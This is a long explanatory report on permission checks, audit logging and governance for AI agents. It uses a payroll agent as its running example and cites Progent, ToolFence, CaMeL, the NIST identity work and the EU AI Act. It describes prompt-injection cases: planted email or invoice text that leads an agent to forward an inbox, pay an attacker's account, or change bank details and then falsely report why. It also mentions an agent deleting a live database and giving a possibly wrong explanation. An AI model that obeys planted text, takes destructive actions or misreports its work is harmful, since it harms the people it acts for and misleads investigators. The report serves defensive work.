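Google's system for authorizing every request to its cloud programming interfaces kept crashing and restarting, according to the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes (2025). According to Google's incident report, quoted by Willison (2025), the failure came from code for extra policy checks that Google had added two weeks earlier without proper error handling. The faulty part of that code didn't run until someone changed a policy.

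These outages support a practical argument for exemption, that checking every action can stop all work. But if the system let everything through whenever a check stopped working, an attacker would have a good reason to disable it. A late reconciliation is also much easier to fix than a leaked account history. For the payroll agent, refusing changes to bank details during an outage would be sensible unless payday was very close.

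### What Google and Cloudflare have shown

Google and Cloudflare mainly describe their designs and give no measurements of how well they work. In *Going Beyond Zero*, Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026) write that early prototypes and deployments inside Google have improved the detection of access abuse. They don't say by how much, but they promise further papers. Kane Narraway, a security manager at the design company Canva, calls Google's paper "aspirational" in an article that InfoQ quotes, and notes that Google hasn't built all the components.

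Cloudflare offers even less evidence of use. Silverlock calls the model a reference architecture, and the reconciliation agent is a worked example, not a report of a test. Some components, such as the binding of a token to a key, rely on existing standards, but the Trust Ratchet and the coordination between the harness and the network do not. Cloudflare also sells network security services, so it benefits if companies enforce permissions on the network.

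There is more evidence about individual parts of these designs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) found that setting separate permissions for every task is feasible. Companies give employees permissions by role because nobody could reissue them for each piece of work. An agent's task arrives as text that software can read, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the task. Surapani and colleagues warn that if the language model carrying out the task also writes its own permissions, someone who manipulates the model can influence both its actions and its permissions. Cloudflare avoids that problem by having people approve the templates.

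### The cost of checking at machine speed

One of the main arguments for exempting agents is that checks take too long. If a job has 500 actions, a person who spends ten seconds approving each one needs 83 minutes, while automatic checks that take 20 milliseconds each add ten seconds to the whole job.

Measured times for a check vary, but 20 milliseconds is a reasonable figure. *AgentWall* (2026) timed a rule checker that runs on the same computer as the agent. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) timed a more elaborate check, including recording the decision, over 10,000 simulated runs. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) timed a hosted service, excluding the time a request takes to travel there and back. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) combined fast checks with a language model that judges only the doubtful cases. The last column multiplies each typical time by 500.

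| Check | Typical time per action | Time for 500 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval (assumed) | 10 seconds | 83 minutes |
| Automatic check (assumed) | 20 milliseconds | 10 seconds |
| Rules on the same computer (*AgentWall*) | 0.2 milliseconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Policy check with a record (*Sovereign Agentic Loops*) | 12 milliseconds | 6 seconds |
| Hosted service (*Before the Tool Call*) | 53 milliseconds | 27 seconds |
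| Language model for every action (Sequeira and colleagues) | 1.2 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Language model for 3.1 percent of actions (Sequeira and colleagues) | About 37 milliseconds | 18 seconds |

How much this matters depends on how fast the agent works. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) puts each agent action at 100 milliseconds to several seconds, mostly spent waiting for the model and the tools. If each action takes two seconds, the job takes about 17 minutes and the 20-millisecond checks add one percent. If each action takes 100 milliseconds, the checks add 20 percent, which people might notice. A credential that lasts for the whole task adds little time, because issuing one takes tens of milliseconds and a short task needs only one.

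The number of requests isn't a serious obstacle either. Valente and Zalewski write that Google needs to authorize tens of millions of actions per second. AWS already requires a permission check for every call to its programming interfaces. IT Brew's *AWS doubles down on IAM and network protection capabilities at re:Inforce* (2025) reports that AWS's security chief said in June 2025 that the system handled 1.2 billion calls per second. However, those checks compare a request with written rules and don't assess what an agent intends.

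More thorough checks take longer. Surapani and colleagues expect it to take tens to hundreds of milliseconds to check whether an action fits the task and where its details came from. *SARC* (2026) recommends against any check that needs another call to a language model, because the call doubles the wait and is as unpredictable as the agent. Sequeira and colleagues show that a system can reserve such calls for a small share of actions, but an attacker could try to overload it by flooding it with doubtful requests that all need the slow check.

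The Trust Ratchet's overhead is the hardest to estimate. It is one of several methods that track where sensitive data goes, and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that existing ones slow agents down substantially. Cloudflare's version should add less overhead in one respect, because it restricts the whole task instead of following each piece of data. But whenever permissions shrink, the agent has to wait for the slowest enforcement point to confirm, and Silverlock gives no timings.

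Speed is therefore a good reason not to have a person or a second language model review every action, but it is not a good reason to skip a simple automatic check, except perhaps for unusually fast agents.

### Work refused by mistake

Wrong refusals can cost far more time than the checks themselves. Let n be the number of actions, t the time per check, f the share of actions wrongly refused, and c the time somebody needs to sort out each refusal. If nearly all the actions are legitimate, the total cost is about

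n(t + fc).

Checking the 500 actions at 20 milliseconds each takes ten seconds. If the check wrongly refuses 0.4 percent of them, as Anthropic's classifier did in its tests, there will be two wrong refusals, and an employee who spends five minutes on each will lose ten minutes. Halving the wrong refusals would save five minutes, while making the check twice as fast would save five seconds. An agent that can find another way without help would greatly reduce the time the employee spends on refusals.

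The error rate depends heavily on how familiar the work is. Sequeira and colleagues built a system that learns what normal work looks like from earlier runs. On tasks similar to those runs, it wrongly blocked 3.6 percent of legitimate runs and stopped 96.8 percent of attacks. On two established sets of test tasks that it hadn't learned from, it wrongly blocked 35.6 percent of legitimate runs. Some of those tasks relied on text from outsiders for important details, which made them look like attacks. In the same study, a stricter defence called CaMeL stopped 99.3 percent of attacks on the same two sets but let only 31 percent of legitimate runs through.

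Surapani and colleagues complain that studies almost never report how often a system wrongly refuses an action, even though a system that refused everything would stop every attack. Google and Cloudflare don't report this rate for their designs either, but Silverlock concedes that a broad ratchet policy will refuse harmless actions along with malicious ones. Wrong refusals should be less of a problem for the nightly reconciliation, which needs the same few permissions every time, than for an assistant whose tasks change from hour to hour.

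Frequent refusals also create pressure to add permissions, as AWS's guidance describes, and a company could widen Cloudflare's templates in the same way. Silverlock requires that the data's owner support any request for more permissions and that the request include evidence of failed work. The task already running keeps its original ceiling. These safeguards give somebody time to consider whether the agent should be doing the refused action at all.

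## Research on permissions that change during a task

Cloudflare's design can remove an agent's permissions while it works but doesn't restore them during the same task. Researchers have also studied permissions that recover or grow. The underlying idea is more than twenty years old, and many of its first examples involved music and e-books.

### Usage control

A traditional access control system checks whether someone may open a file, then lets them keep using it without checking again. In *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004), Park and Sandhu proposed usage control (UCON), in which the system checks permission before use begins and can check again while it continues.

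Three kinds of requirement can affect the decision. Authorizations depend on attributes of the user and the object, such as a membership or a price. Obligations are things the user has to do, such as keeping an advertisement on the screen. Conditions concern the surroundings, such as the time of day or whether the system is under attack. Let A(s), B(s) and C(s) be true when the user meets each kind of requirement at time s. A use that began at time 0 may continue at time t only if

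A(s) ∧ B(s) ∧ C(s) for every s from 0 to t.

If any of them becomes false, the system ends the use.

The use itself can also change an attribute. If a listener has $3 of prepaid credit and music costs $1 an hour, the credit runs out and the music stops after three hours. A system that checked the credit only at the start would let the music continue. The provider could also cancel the membership after one hour, and the next check would stop the music. Park and Sandhu noted that systems rarely implemented this kind of immediate revocation.

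Under UCON, the payroll server would stop the manager's agent when she changed departments, even if its token hadn't expired. If the server repeated the check only every five minutes, the agent could keep working for up to five minutes after her move.

*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) calls UCON the closest predecessor of its own model for agents, but notes that UCON wasn't designed for users that choose their own operations or for effects in other people's systems. Both make agents harder to control than a music player. Checking that the manager still has her job doesn't show whether the agent's chosen action is sensible, and stopping the agent doesn't bring back an email it has already sent.

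### Authority that depends on evidence

Shajari extends continuous control from a single use to everything an agent may do. The principal sets a ceiling on the agent's authority. Within that ceiling, the agent's effective authority depends on current evidence, such as test results, of how well it can do the work.

A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if

Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, Xₜ),

where Xₜ describes the agent and its surroundings at that time. Suppose a company tested a trading agent in calm markets. During a crash the results are still genuine, so they remain valid, but they no longer apply. The company may then have no good evidence that the agent can trade unsupervised, even though nobody has changed the agent.

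The evidence supports claims, such as that the agent can trade safely by itself, and the company's policy turns those claims into permissions. Besides listing allowed actions, permissions can limit the size of an order, require a person's approval or restrict the agent to simulated trading. Effective authority must never be more permissive than the ceiling in any of these respects. It can shrink when evidence stops applying and recover when the evidence applies again. An agent that learns a new skill doesn't gain permission to use it, and may lose some permissions until somebody tests the changed agent.

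### An order approved under version 41

Effective authority has a version number that goes up by one whenever the authority expands or shrinks. Shajari uses this number to handle outdated approvals. The example below follows Shajari's, with invented amounts.

1. Under version 41, the agent may place orders of up to $10,000. The system approves an order for $8,000, attaches the number 41 to the approval and puts the order in a queue.
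2. New evidence reduces the agent's limit to $1,000, and the version becomes 42.
3. A program takes the order from the queue to send it to the broker. The enforcement point compares 41 with 42 and refuses the order.
4. If the policy allows another attempt, the agent has to request the order again. The system decides under version 42, and $8,000 is now too much.

Nobody edited the policy or cancelled a credential. A program that checked only whether the order had an approval would have sent it.

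Comparing version numbers is simple, but it can block actions that are still allowed. The enforcement point would also refuse a queued order for $500, although it fits within the new limit. Shajari's prototype has one version number for everything an agent may do for a principal, so changing one permission also invalidates approvals for unrelated actions. Software can repeat a request quickly, but if the original action needed a person's approval, that person may have to approve it again.

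*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) has a similar fixed ceiling but also requires a currently valid lease (a temporary permission) for each protected action. One lease must cover the whole action, so an agent with one lease to read the salary file and another to email an accountant couldn't combine them to email the file to the accountant.

### What Shajari tested

Shajari built a prototype on an open-source trading project with a simulated broker. In one test, when the market moved from familiar to unfamiliar conditions, the agent's order limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000, and the agent could only propose simulated orders for someone else to release. Its authority recovered when the market returned to normal. The principal's ceiling stayed at $30,000 throughout. In a control test, changing the colour theme of a dashboard had no effect on the agent's authority or the version number.

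In another test, two policies received the same evidence about a market change. The cautious policy reduced the limit to $1,000 and ended live trading, while the other allowed live orders up to $5,000. The evidence therefore doesn't determine how much authority an agent should have, and somebody still has to decide how much risk to accept.

The prototype also refused an order approved under version 1 after the authority had moved to version 2, and the order never reached the simulated broker. But the test gave the old approval directly to the enforcement point, which ran on the same system, instead of sending it through a queue. It also didn't cover the moment between the final check and the trade. If authority changes then, a real broker could still execute the order unless it compares the versions as part of executing the trade.

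These tests show that the software follows its design in one field, but they don't measure how often agents cause harm with or without it. The prototype also responds only to changes that somebody has linked to the evidence in advance. If nobody had recorded that the agent's test results depended on calm markets, a crash wouldn't have reduced the agent's authority.

### Progent: a policy for each task

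In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) measured how well changing permissions stop attacks. Their system checks every tool call an agent makes, including the tool's name and the details the agent supplies. An ordinary program compares the call with a policy and blocks anything the policy doesn't allow. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent reads any outside content, and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

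In their example, a user asks an agent to do the jobs listed in an email from Alice. The first policy lets the agent search only for that email. In it, Alice asks for a Slack message summarizing recent emails, so the model proposes adding tools to read email and post to Slack. Once the agent knows the user's Slack name, the model limits posts to that name. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. The policy doesn't allow the agent to send email, so the program blocks the attempt.

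The planted text might also trick the model that writes the policy. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy with the current one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. A program that solves logical problems makes the comparison, so the model can propose a wider policy but can't put it into effect alone.

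Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with planted instructions. According to the 2026 revision of their work, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. On the Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten kinds of agent, the share fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Shi and colleagues show task completion in charts and describe it as maintained on AgentDojo and comparable on ASB.

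In these tests, Progent automatically approved every expansion to simulate a careless user, so the results are evidence that the model wrote good policies, not that approval of expansions works. Without any updates, the first policy reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5 percent.

The agent in the main tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. With Claude Sonnet 4, a more resistant model, attacks succeeded 6.8 percent of the time without Progent and 0.5 percent with it, a reduction of more than nine tenths.

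### ToolFence and CaMeL: checking where a value came from

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) focuses on attacks that use the right tool with the wrong details. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, and a planted message gives a different account. The tool and amount are still what the user wanted. ToolFence accepts the recipient only if it came from the bill, and allows the payment only once.

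A language model writes these requirements from the user's request, without seeing outside text, and an ordinary program checks each call against them. If the agent needs a permission that the model left out, a separate model reviews the request for that permission. When Li and colleagues removed ToolFence's checks on details such as the recipient, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 5.1 to 24.0 percent in one test.

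A value from the right source can still be wrong. In a test with 285 unauthorized requests, ToolFence let five through, all from one task in which the user's own request listed the attacker's account as a new landlord's. The payroll agent has the same weakness. ToolFence could require the new bank account to come from the employee's email, but that wouldn't show that the employee wrote the message.

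CaMeL is stricter. One model plans the work from the user's request, and another processes untrusted text but has no control over the plan. A program tracks where each value came from and checks that origin before a tool call. The CaMeL figures in this table come from Li and colleagues, who tested it alongside their own competing system.

| System and test | Who writes the policy | Successful attacks, without and with the system | Tasks completed with no attack, without and with the system | Tasks completed under attack, without and with the system |
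|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | A model, plus a general rule allowing harmless reading | 39.9% → 1.0% | Maintained | Maintained |
| Progent, ASB | A model | 70.3% → 3.9% | Comparable | Comparable |
| ToolFence, AgentDojo | A model | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% | 55.2% → 62.1% |
| ToolFence, ASB | A model | 40.2% → 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% | 46.3% → 48.4% |
| ToolFence, AgentLAB | A model | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% | 35.1% → 50.3% |
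| CaMeL, AgentDojo | A model writes the plan | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 43.1% | 55.2% → 45.2% |

The ToolFence and CaMeL rows use the model Qwen3-max and a different mix of attacks, so they aren't directly comparable with the Progent rows.

On AgentDojo, ToolFence lowered task completion by two percentage points when nobody attacked the agent and raised it by about seven when somebody did. About a third of the tasks failed with no check and no attack, so the agent's own mistakes caused far more failures than ToolFence's refusals did. CaMeL also stopped the attacks, but it lowered task completion by 23 points and took an average of 81.7 seconds per task, compared with 10.3 for ToolFence and 6.3 with no defence.

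No attacks succeeded against either system on AgentDojo, so the test can no longer show which is safer. AgentLAB is harder because it spreads an attack across several records that the agent reads during a long task, and each step looks like part of the work. ToolFence did better there than the other defences Li and colleagues tried, but 29.4 percent of attacks still succeeded. A company shouldn't rely on such a check alone if one successful attack could empty its bank account.

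### Plans that are incomplete when the work starts

Zhou and Zhang reviewed this research in November 2026. One problem they identify is that the first policy can leave out something essential, because a user usually gives an agent a goal and the agent finds out what it needs along the way.

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence with and without the ability to add permissions during a task. Under attack on ASB, an agent using the model Llama 3.3 completed 35.8 percent of its tasks when ToolFence could not add permissions and 44.3 percent when it could add them after review. With no protection, the agent completed 40.1 percent. Allowing additions raised the share of attacks that succeeded only slightly, from 4.8 to 5.1 percent.

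Zhou and Zhang suggest first giving the agent limited permission to explore. An agent preparing a report could look through a list of records, work out which ones it needs, and then request access to those. This avoids giving it access to every record at the start because nobody yet knows which ones matter.

A policy can also fit the agent's plan perfectly and still allow too much. If the agent plans to send the records to an outside analysis service when it could process them locally, a check that asks only whether each call fits the plan would allow it. If G is the set of permissions the agent already has and A(π) is the set that plan π needs, Zhou and Zhang would have the agent first look for a good enough plan with

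A(π) ⊆ G,

and ask for more only if it can't find one. This depends on somebody defining "good enough", because the least intrusive plan may also produce a worse report.

### Effects that outlast an approval

A check made when an agent submits a request can't account for everything that happens afterwards. Shajari's version number can stop an order still waiting in a queue, but Zhou and Zhang also consider requests that have already left the company. Suppose an agent orders a laptop and the shop's server doesn't reply. If the manager then withdraws permission, the agent can't order again, but she still doesn't know whether the first order went through.

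If the agent still has permission and tries again, the company may get two laptops. Shops can prevent this by recognising a repeated order number. But after the first failure, an agent may order from another shop or split the order into parts, so the second attempt no longer looks like a repeat.

Delegation can cause the same problem. An agent allowed to buy one laptop might ask two other agents to buy it. If each of them is allowed to buy one, both can stay within their limits and the company again gets two. The solution is a shared record in which an agent reserves the purchase before ordering. For a single task, ToolFence similarly reserves the permitted use before a call and keeps it reserved if the outcome is unknown. That prevents a second purchase, but the work may stop until someone finds out what happened to the first.

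### A permitted read followed by a permitted send

Checking each call separately can miss a leak that takes two permitted actions, such as reading the salary file and then emailing an outside accountant.

Progent's Slack example shows how easily this could happen. The policy fixes who receives the message but allows any text. That is harmless when the recipient is the user. If the agent were asked to post a summary in a channel shared with a client, a planted instruction could get it to include a password from one of the emails. The policy would allow both reading the email and posting in the channel.

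Zhou and Zhang describe systems that attach labels to data and carry them through the agent's work. A summary of a confidential file would then be labeled confidential too, and the system could refuse to send it to a client. This is more selective than Cloudflare's approach, which closes routes for the whole task once the agent has read protected data. But the labels have to be accurate, and someone has to decide when the agent may release a summary that contains only harmless facts.

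The restriction also has to reach the system that sends the data. Suppose a policy allows an agent to send one approved summary to Alice, but the company gives the agent a token that permits sending any mail. The mail server can check the token correctly and still let the agent send the salary file to Bob. Either the server must enforce the restriction itself, or something else must enforce it before the request gets there.

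### Can anyone write the right policy in advance?

These problems support a serious objection to checking agents against a policy. Nobody knows in advance everything a task will need, so a narrow policy will block useful work and a broad one will let attacks through.

One reply is to derive the policy from each task instead of writing one for every possible task. The results for Progent's first policies are good evidence that this can work, but many of the test tasks had clearly defined goals. A request to "sort out my inbox" leaves it much less clear which messages the agent may delete or forward. Shi and colleagues also assume that the request is honest, and they acknowledge that an ambiguous request can produce a policy that allows too much.

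A model may also lack knowledge that a person has. Most of Progent's failures on ASB involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues found that rules written by people who knew which tools to trust could stop all of these attacks. A company could write such rules once for its most dangerous tools and leave the details of each task to the model.

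The other reply is to have a person review any expansion. On AgentDojo, only 6 percent of policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer would see far fewer requests than someone who approves every action. No attack succeeded with this review. But Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow payments to just anyone. Real reviewers may be less careful, as Yan's experiment suggests.

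Careful review could also prevent few additional attacks on AgentDojo, where only 1 percent succeeded even with automatic approval of every expansion. It could matter more against the long attacks in AgentLAB, but those are harder to recognise. Li and colleagues found that an attacker could make a harmful action look like a necessary step, and that the reviewing model might then approve too broad a permission. A person who relied on the same records could make the same mistake.

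The objection is therefore convincing against a policy that nobody can change during the task, but much weaker against one that can expand after review. The payroll agent's initial policy could allow it to read one employee's email and propose a change to that employee's bank details. If the agent then tried to change a colleague's details, the manager would have to approve the wider permission. The request should show her which employee would be added and which message prompted it.

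## Recording what agents do: the NIST project and EU law

Even a good policy lets some harmful actions through, and then somebody has to work out what happened. Suppose the payroll agent changes an employee's bank account, and three weeks later he reports that his salary never arrived. How much an investigator can learn from the payroll system's audit log depends largely on whose login the agent used.

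### Two log lines for the same change

If the agent used the manager's own login, the entry might look like this:

```
14:02:11 user=manager action=update record=4471 field=bank_account
```

If the agent had its own identity and was acting for her, it might look like this:

```
14:02:11 user=manager actor=payroll-agent action=update record=4471 field=bank_account
```

The first entry shows only that someone or something with the manager's login made the change. She may not remember whether she did it herself. If she redirected the salary on purpose, she can blame the agent, and nothing in the log contradicts her. The company lacks non-repudiation, the security term for evidence strong enough that people can't credibly deny what they did.

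The second entry points to the agent. The investigator can list everything else it changed that day and look for the same mistake, and the company can suspend the agent without locking the manager out of her account. But the entry doesn't show what caused the change. The manager may have asked for it, an invoice may have contained a planted instruction, or a thief may have copied the agent's token.

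Entries of the first kind seem to be common. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, compares letting an agent use your login to giving another person your password. Its members report that private equity firms have deployed assistants that log in to email and document systems this way. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, also describes people handing their credentials to agents as "a common pattern". An agent running on an employee's laptop under her account causes the same problem, even if she never gives it a password.

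### How a token can carry both names

The token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues, which distinguishes impersonation from delegation, also provides a way to record the difference. It uses a common token format that consists of a short list of statements, or claims, usually with a digital signature. The "sub" claim (for subject) identifies the person whose authority is in use, and the "act" claim (for actor) identifies whoever is using it. The payroll agent's token might include:

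```
"sub": "manager@company.example",
"act": { "sub": "payroll-agent" },
"scope": "payroll.write"
```

To get this token, the agent's software sends the authorization server two other tokens, one for the manager and one for the agent. If it sends only the manager's, the server can issue only an impersonation token, which does not name the agent. The manager's token can include a "may_act" claim that identifies who is allowed to act for her, which helps the server refuse anyone else.

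Agents can pass work on to other agents. Suppose the payroll agent gives the job to a second agent that specialises in bank forms. The new token lists the form agent as the current actor and keeps the payroll agent as an earlier one:

```
"act": { "sub": "form-agent", "act": { "sub": "payroll-agent" } }
```

Under the standard, the payroll server must ignore earlier actors in the chain when it decides whether to allow the request. An investigator can still use them afterwards to trace the job back to the payroll agent.

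The standard provides no consistent way to show what kind of actor is involved, according to *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026). The actor in the standard's own example is an administrator, so an "act" claim doesn't prove that software made the request. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds that the standard has no common rules for preserving and validating a chain of actors over several exchanges. An investigator may be unable to tell whether a system along the way left an actor out. Both documents propose fixes, but they are only drafts.

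The payroll server also has to copy both names into its log. A company can issue good tokens and still get the first kind of entry because the server records only the subject.

### What NIST has proposed

In February 2026 Booth and colleagues published their concept paper for the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example security systems from commercial products. They proposed a project to show how organisations can tell agents from people, link each agent to the user it acts for, and record its actions under its own identity. The project would also track where an agent's prompts and data came from, which could help explain a change like the one in the payroll log.

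The paper consists mostly of questions. Besides the one about least privilege, they include how agents can log their actions and intent "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner", and how to link those actions to a person's authorization. The project would start with agents inside an organisation and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later.

The paper proposes a demonstration intended to produce a practice guide that organisations could choose to follow.

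NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk by one of the paper's co-authors. SpruceID, which sells digital identity technology, argued in its response that every agent needs a lasting identity that can be traced to a responsible legal person, and that its permissions should last only as long as a task.

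A separate NIST request about securing agents drew similar answers. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Cloudflare and the OpenID Foundation among the respondents that wanted agents to have unique, verifiable identities. Several respondents sell identity or security products, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. But the case for separate identities doesn't depend on their support, because the two log lines show what information an investigator loses when agents don't have their own identities.

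NIST has since published a summary of the comments, and in September it finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). A second blog post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed in October. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI". It still describes the work as a potential project and invites comments on a rolling basis.

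In the August post, NIST also argues that approval fatigue undermines the accountability that approvals are supposed to provide. An entry reading "approved by manager" proves that the manager clicked a button, but it is poor evidence that she understood the change, especially if she approved forty others in the same hour.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The main logging and oversight duties in the European Union's AI Act cover only the AI systems it classifies as high-risk. One group, listed in Annex III, includes systems for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The other, under Annex I, consists of AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

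Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, not how much access it has. The recruiter's system that scores CVs would very probably count. The payroll agent probably wouldn't, because updating bank details isn't a decision about hiring or managing anyone. The coding agents at AWS and PocketOS probably wouldn't either, although they could delete live systems.

The Act divides the duties for high-risk systems between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it at work. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the logging requirement, Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* covers how long providers keep the logs, and the appliedAI Institute explains the deployer's duties.

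| Duty | Who has it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | Provider | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Provider | People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, and to interrupt it. |
| Keeping logs (Article 19) | Provider | At least six months, for logs under the provider's control |
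| Keeping logs (Article 26) | Deployer | At least six months |

The deployer must also report serious incidents and suspend a system that presents a serious risk. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change how long either party keeps the logs.

For most systems, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action. It does require providers to design the system to help the people overseeing it stay aware that they may rely on it too much, the same weakness that approval fatigue exposes. A provider could therefore check routine actions automatically and still comply, as long as people could understand what the system was doing and stop it.

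Article 12 is similarly flexible. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help people identify risks, follow the system after its release and monitor its operation. Article 12 lists required fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, so it doesn't make clear whether other logs must name both the agent and the person it acts for.

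These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Systems under Annex III must now comply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those under Annex I from 2 August 2028.

Six months is a fairly short minimum for security investigations. In the Salesloft case, the intruder had access to the company's code repositories from March 2025, and the thefts became known in August. A company that deleted its logs after six months would barely have kept the earliest evidence.

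### What a useful record holds

Neither NIST nor the AI Act specifies a full record of an agent's action. Cloudflare's design comes closer with an Agent Activity Log, which Silverlock describes as collecting events from the components that issue credentials, check tool calls and control network connections. The table shows the log's main fields for the payroll change.

| Field | Entry for the payroll change |
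|---|---|
| Task and template | Run 8812 of "update bank details" |
| Initiating principal | The manager |
| Current actor | The payroll agent |
| Operation | Update |
| Requested and resolved scope | Bank details for employee 4471; one record matched |
| Enforcing component and policy result | Payroll gateway; allowed |
| Outcome | Record changed |
| Correlation identifier | Links this entry to the agent's reading of an email a minute earlier |

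The operation field records whether an agent read data or changed it. This affects how the company responds, because an agent that read 10,000 salary records may have caused a privacy breach, while one that changed them may have stopped everybody's pay. Ordinary application logs often don't make this distinction.

The scope field records both the requested scope and the resolved scope because a request can cover more than it appears to. If an agent asks to update "J. Smith" and the system finds three people with that name, only the resolved scope shows that the request matched all three. The policy result and the outcome can also differ. For example, a gateway may allow an order for a laptop, but the shop may never reply.

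The correlation identifier lets the investigator go beyond the second log line and trace the change to the email, then ask the employee whether he sent it. If the identifier leads to a supplier's invoice instead, the investigator has an obvious reason to suspect planted text.

The log still has gaps because it covers only actions that pass through the components that feed it, and the network component can often record where data went but not what it contained. An agent with another route to the payroll system could make changes that never appear in the log, so an empty log doesn't prove that the agent did nothing. Silverlock advises organisations to record where their coverage is incomplete.

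Someone might also alter the log to hide a theft. One common way to reveal such changes is to link the records with a hash function H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. If rₙ is the nth record, the system stores

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ).

Editing record 40 changes h₄₀ and every fingerprint after it. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company has to keep a recent fingerprint somewhere the intruder can't reach. Even then, the fingerprints show only that nobody has altered the earlier records since that fingerprint was saved, not that the records were accurate or complete. Cloudflare's design leaves protection against tampering to whatever storage system the company uses.

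### Why an agent's own account can't replace the record

An agent's own description of its work, however fluent, is a risky substitute for events collected from several systems. It would be easier to save, but whatever misleads the agent can also make the description false. For example, an attacker could plant an instruction in an invoice that makes the payroll agent change the account and then report that the employee had asked for it. An investigator who had only the agent's report would have no record to check that claim against.

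An agent's account can also be wrong without an attacker, as the PocketOS agent's explanation of the deletion may have been. The request Railway received is much better evidence, because it doesn't depend on what the agent later wrote.

This makes part of NIST's question about logging "actions and intent" hard to answer. Software outside the model can record actions as they happen, but it can't observe intent directly. The nearest substitutes are the user's original request, the permissions approved for the task, and the order of the agent's actions. An agent's stated reasons can still give investigators a lead, and Silverlock would keep them to supplement the other records.

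### Does logging intrude on the people served?

The payroll log contains information about people who never chose to use an agent. A complete record would include the employee's email, which might explain why he changed banks, and his old and new account numbers. It would also give the manager's employer a minute-by-minute account of work done in her name. A thief or a curious colleague could learn more if the company collects more data and keeps it longer.

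Logs can also create security risks. NIST noted in its August post that tokens and keys often end up unprotected in them. The Drift thief searched stolen support cases for such credentials, and a full transcript of an agent's work would be just as attractive to an attacker.

Silverlock replies that useful logging doesn't require a company to save every prompt, response or piece of content. The fields in the table identify the employee's record without including his email or account number. A company would normally log about the same information if a clerk made the change. Nobody records everything a clerk reads and thinks, so keeping an agent's full transcript would be more intrusive than the check a person faces. Jones and colleagues likewise recommend putting only the necessary information in a token, which may mean using a pseudonym for the user.

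Leaving out content also saves storage, though storage is a minor cost. Suppose a company's agents perform 50,000 actions a day and it keeps records for six months. At one kilobyte each, the records take up about nine gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Saving another 50 kilobytes of prompts and documents for every action would add about 460 gigabytes. That is still affordable, but somebody has to protect the data, decide who may read it and make sure it is deleted on time.

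However, a shorter record can leave out something the investigator needs. If the invoice with the planted instruction came from a web page that has since changed, the log shows that the agent read the page but not what was on it. The company also needs the employee's old account number to restore his details. It could store such content separately for a few weeks, with tighter access, and keep the basic record for longer.

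Privacy is therefore a good reason to limit what the company records, who can read it and how long it is kept, but a poor reason to keep no record. The employee whose salary disappeared is among the people the privacy argument is meant to protect, and without a record he may struggle to show that he didn't ask for the change.

### What a log can't do

A log could have helped explain the database deletion at PocketOS, but not stop it. The deletion took nine seconds, so even an alert within a minute would have come too late.

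Logs also deter people better than they deter agents. A clerk who knows that the company records every change may decide not to steal, and a manager whose name appears beside her agent's actions has a reason to set it up carefully. The agent itself has no job to lose. Telling a model about the log might change its behaviour, but a company would need to test that.

Records are most useful when there is still time to act on them. If the payroll company holds each change of bank details for a day and sends the manager a list every morning, she can cancel a suspicious change before any money moves. If she got the list after payday, she could only use it to identify which salaries to try to recover.
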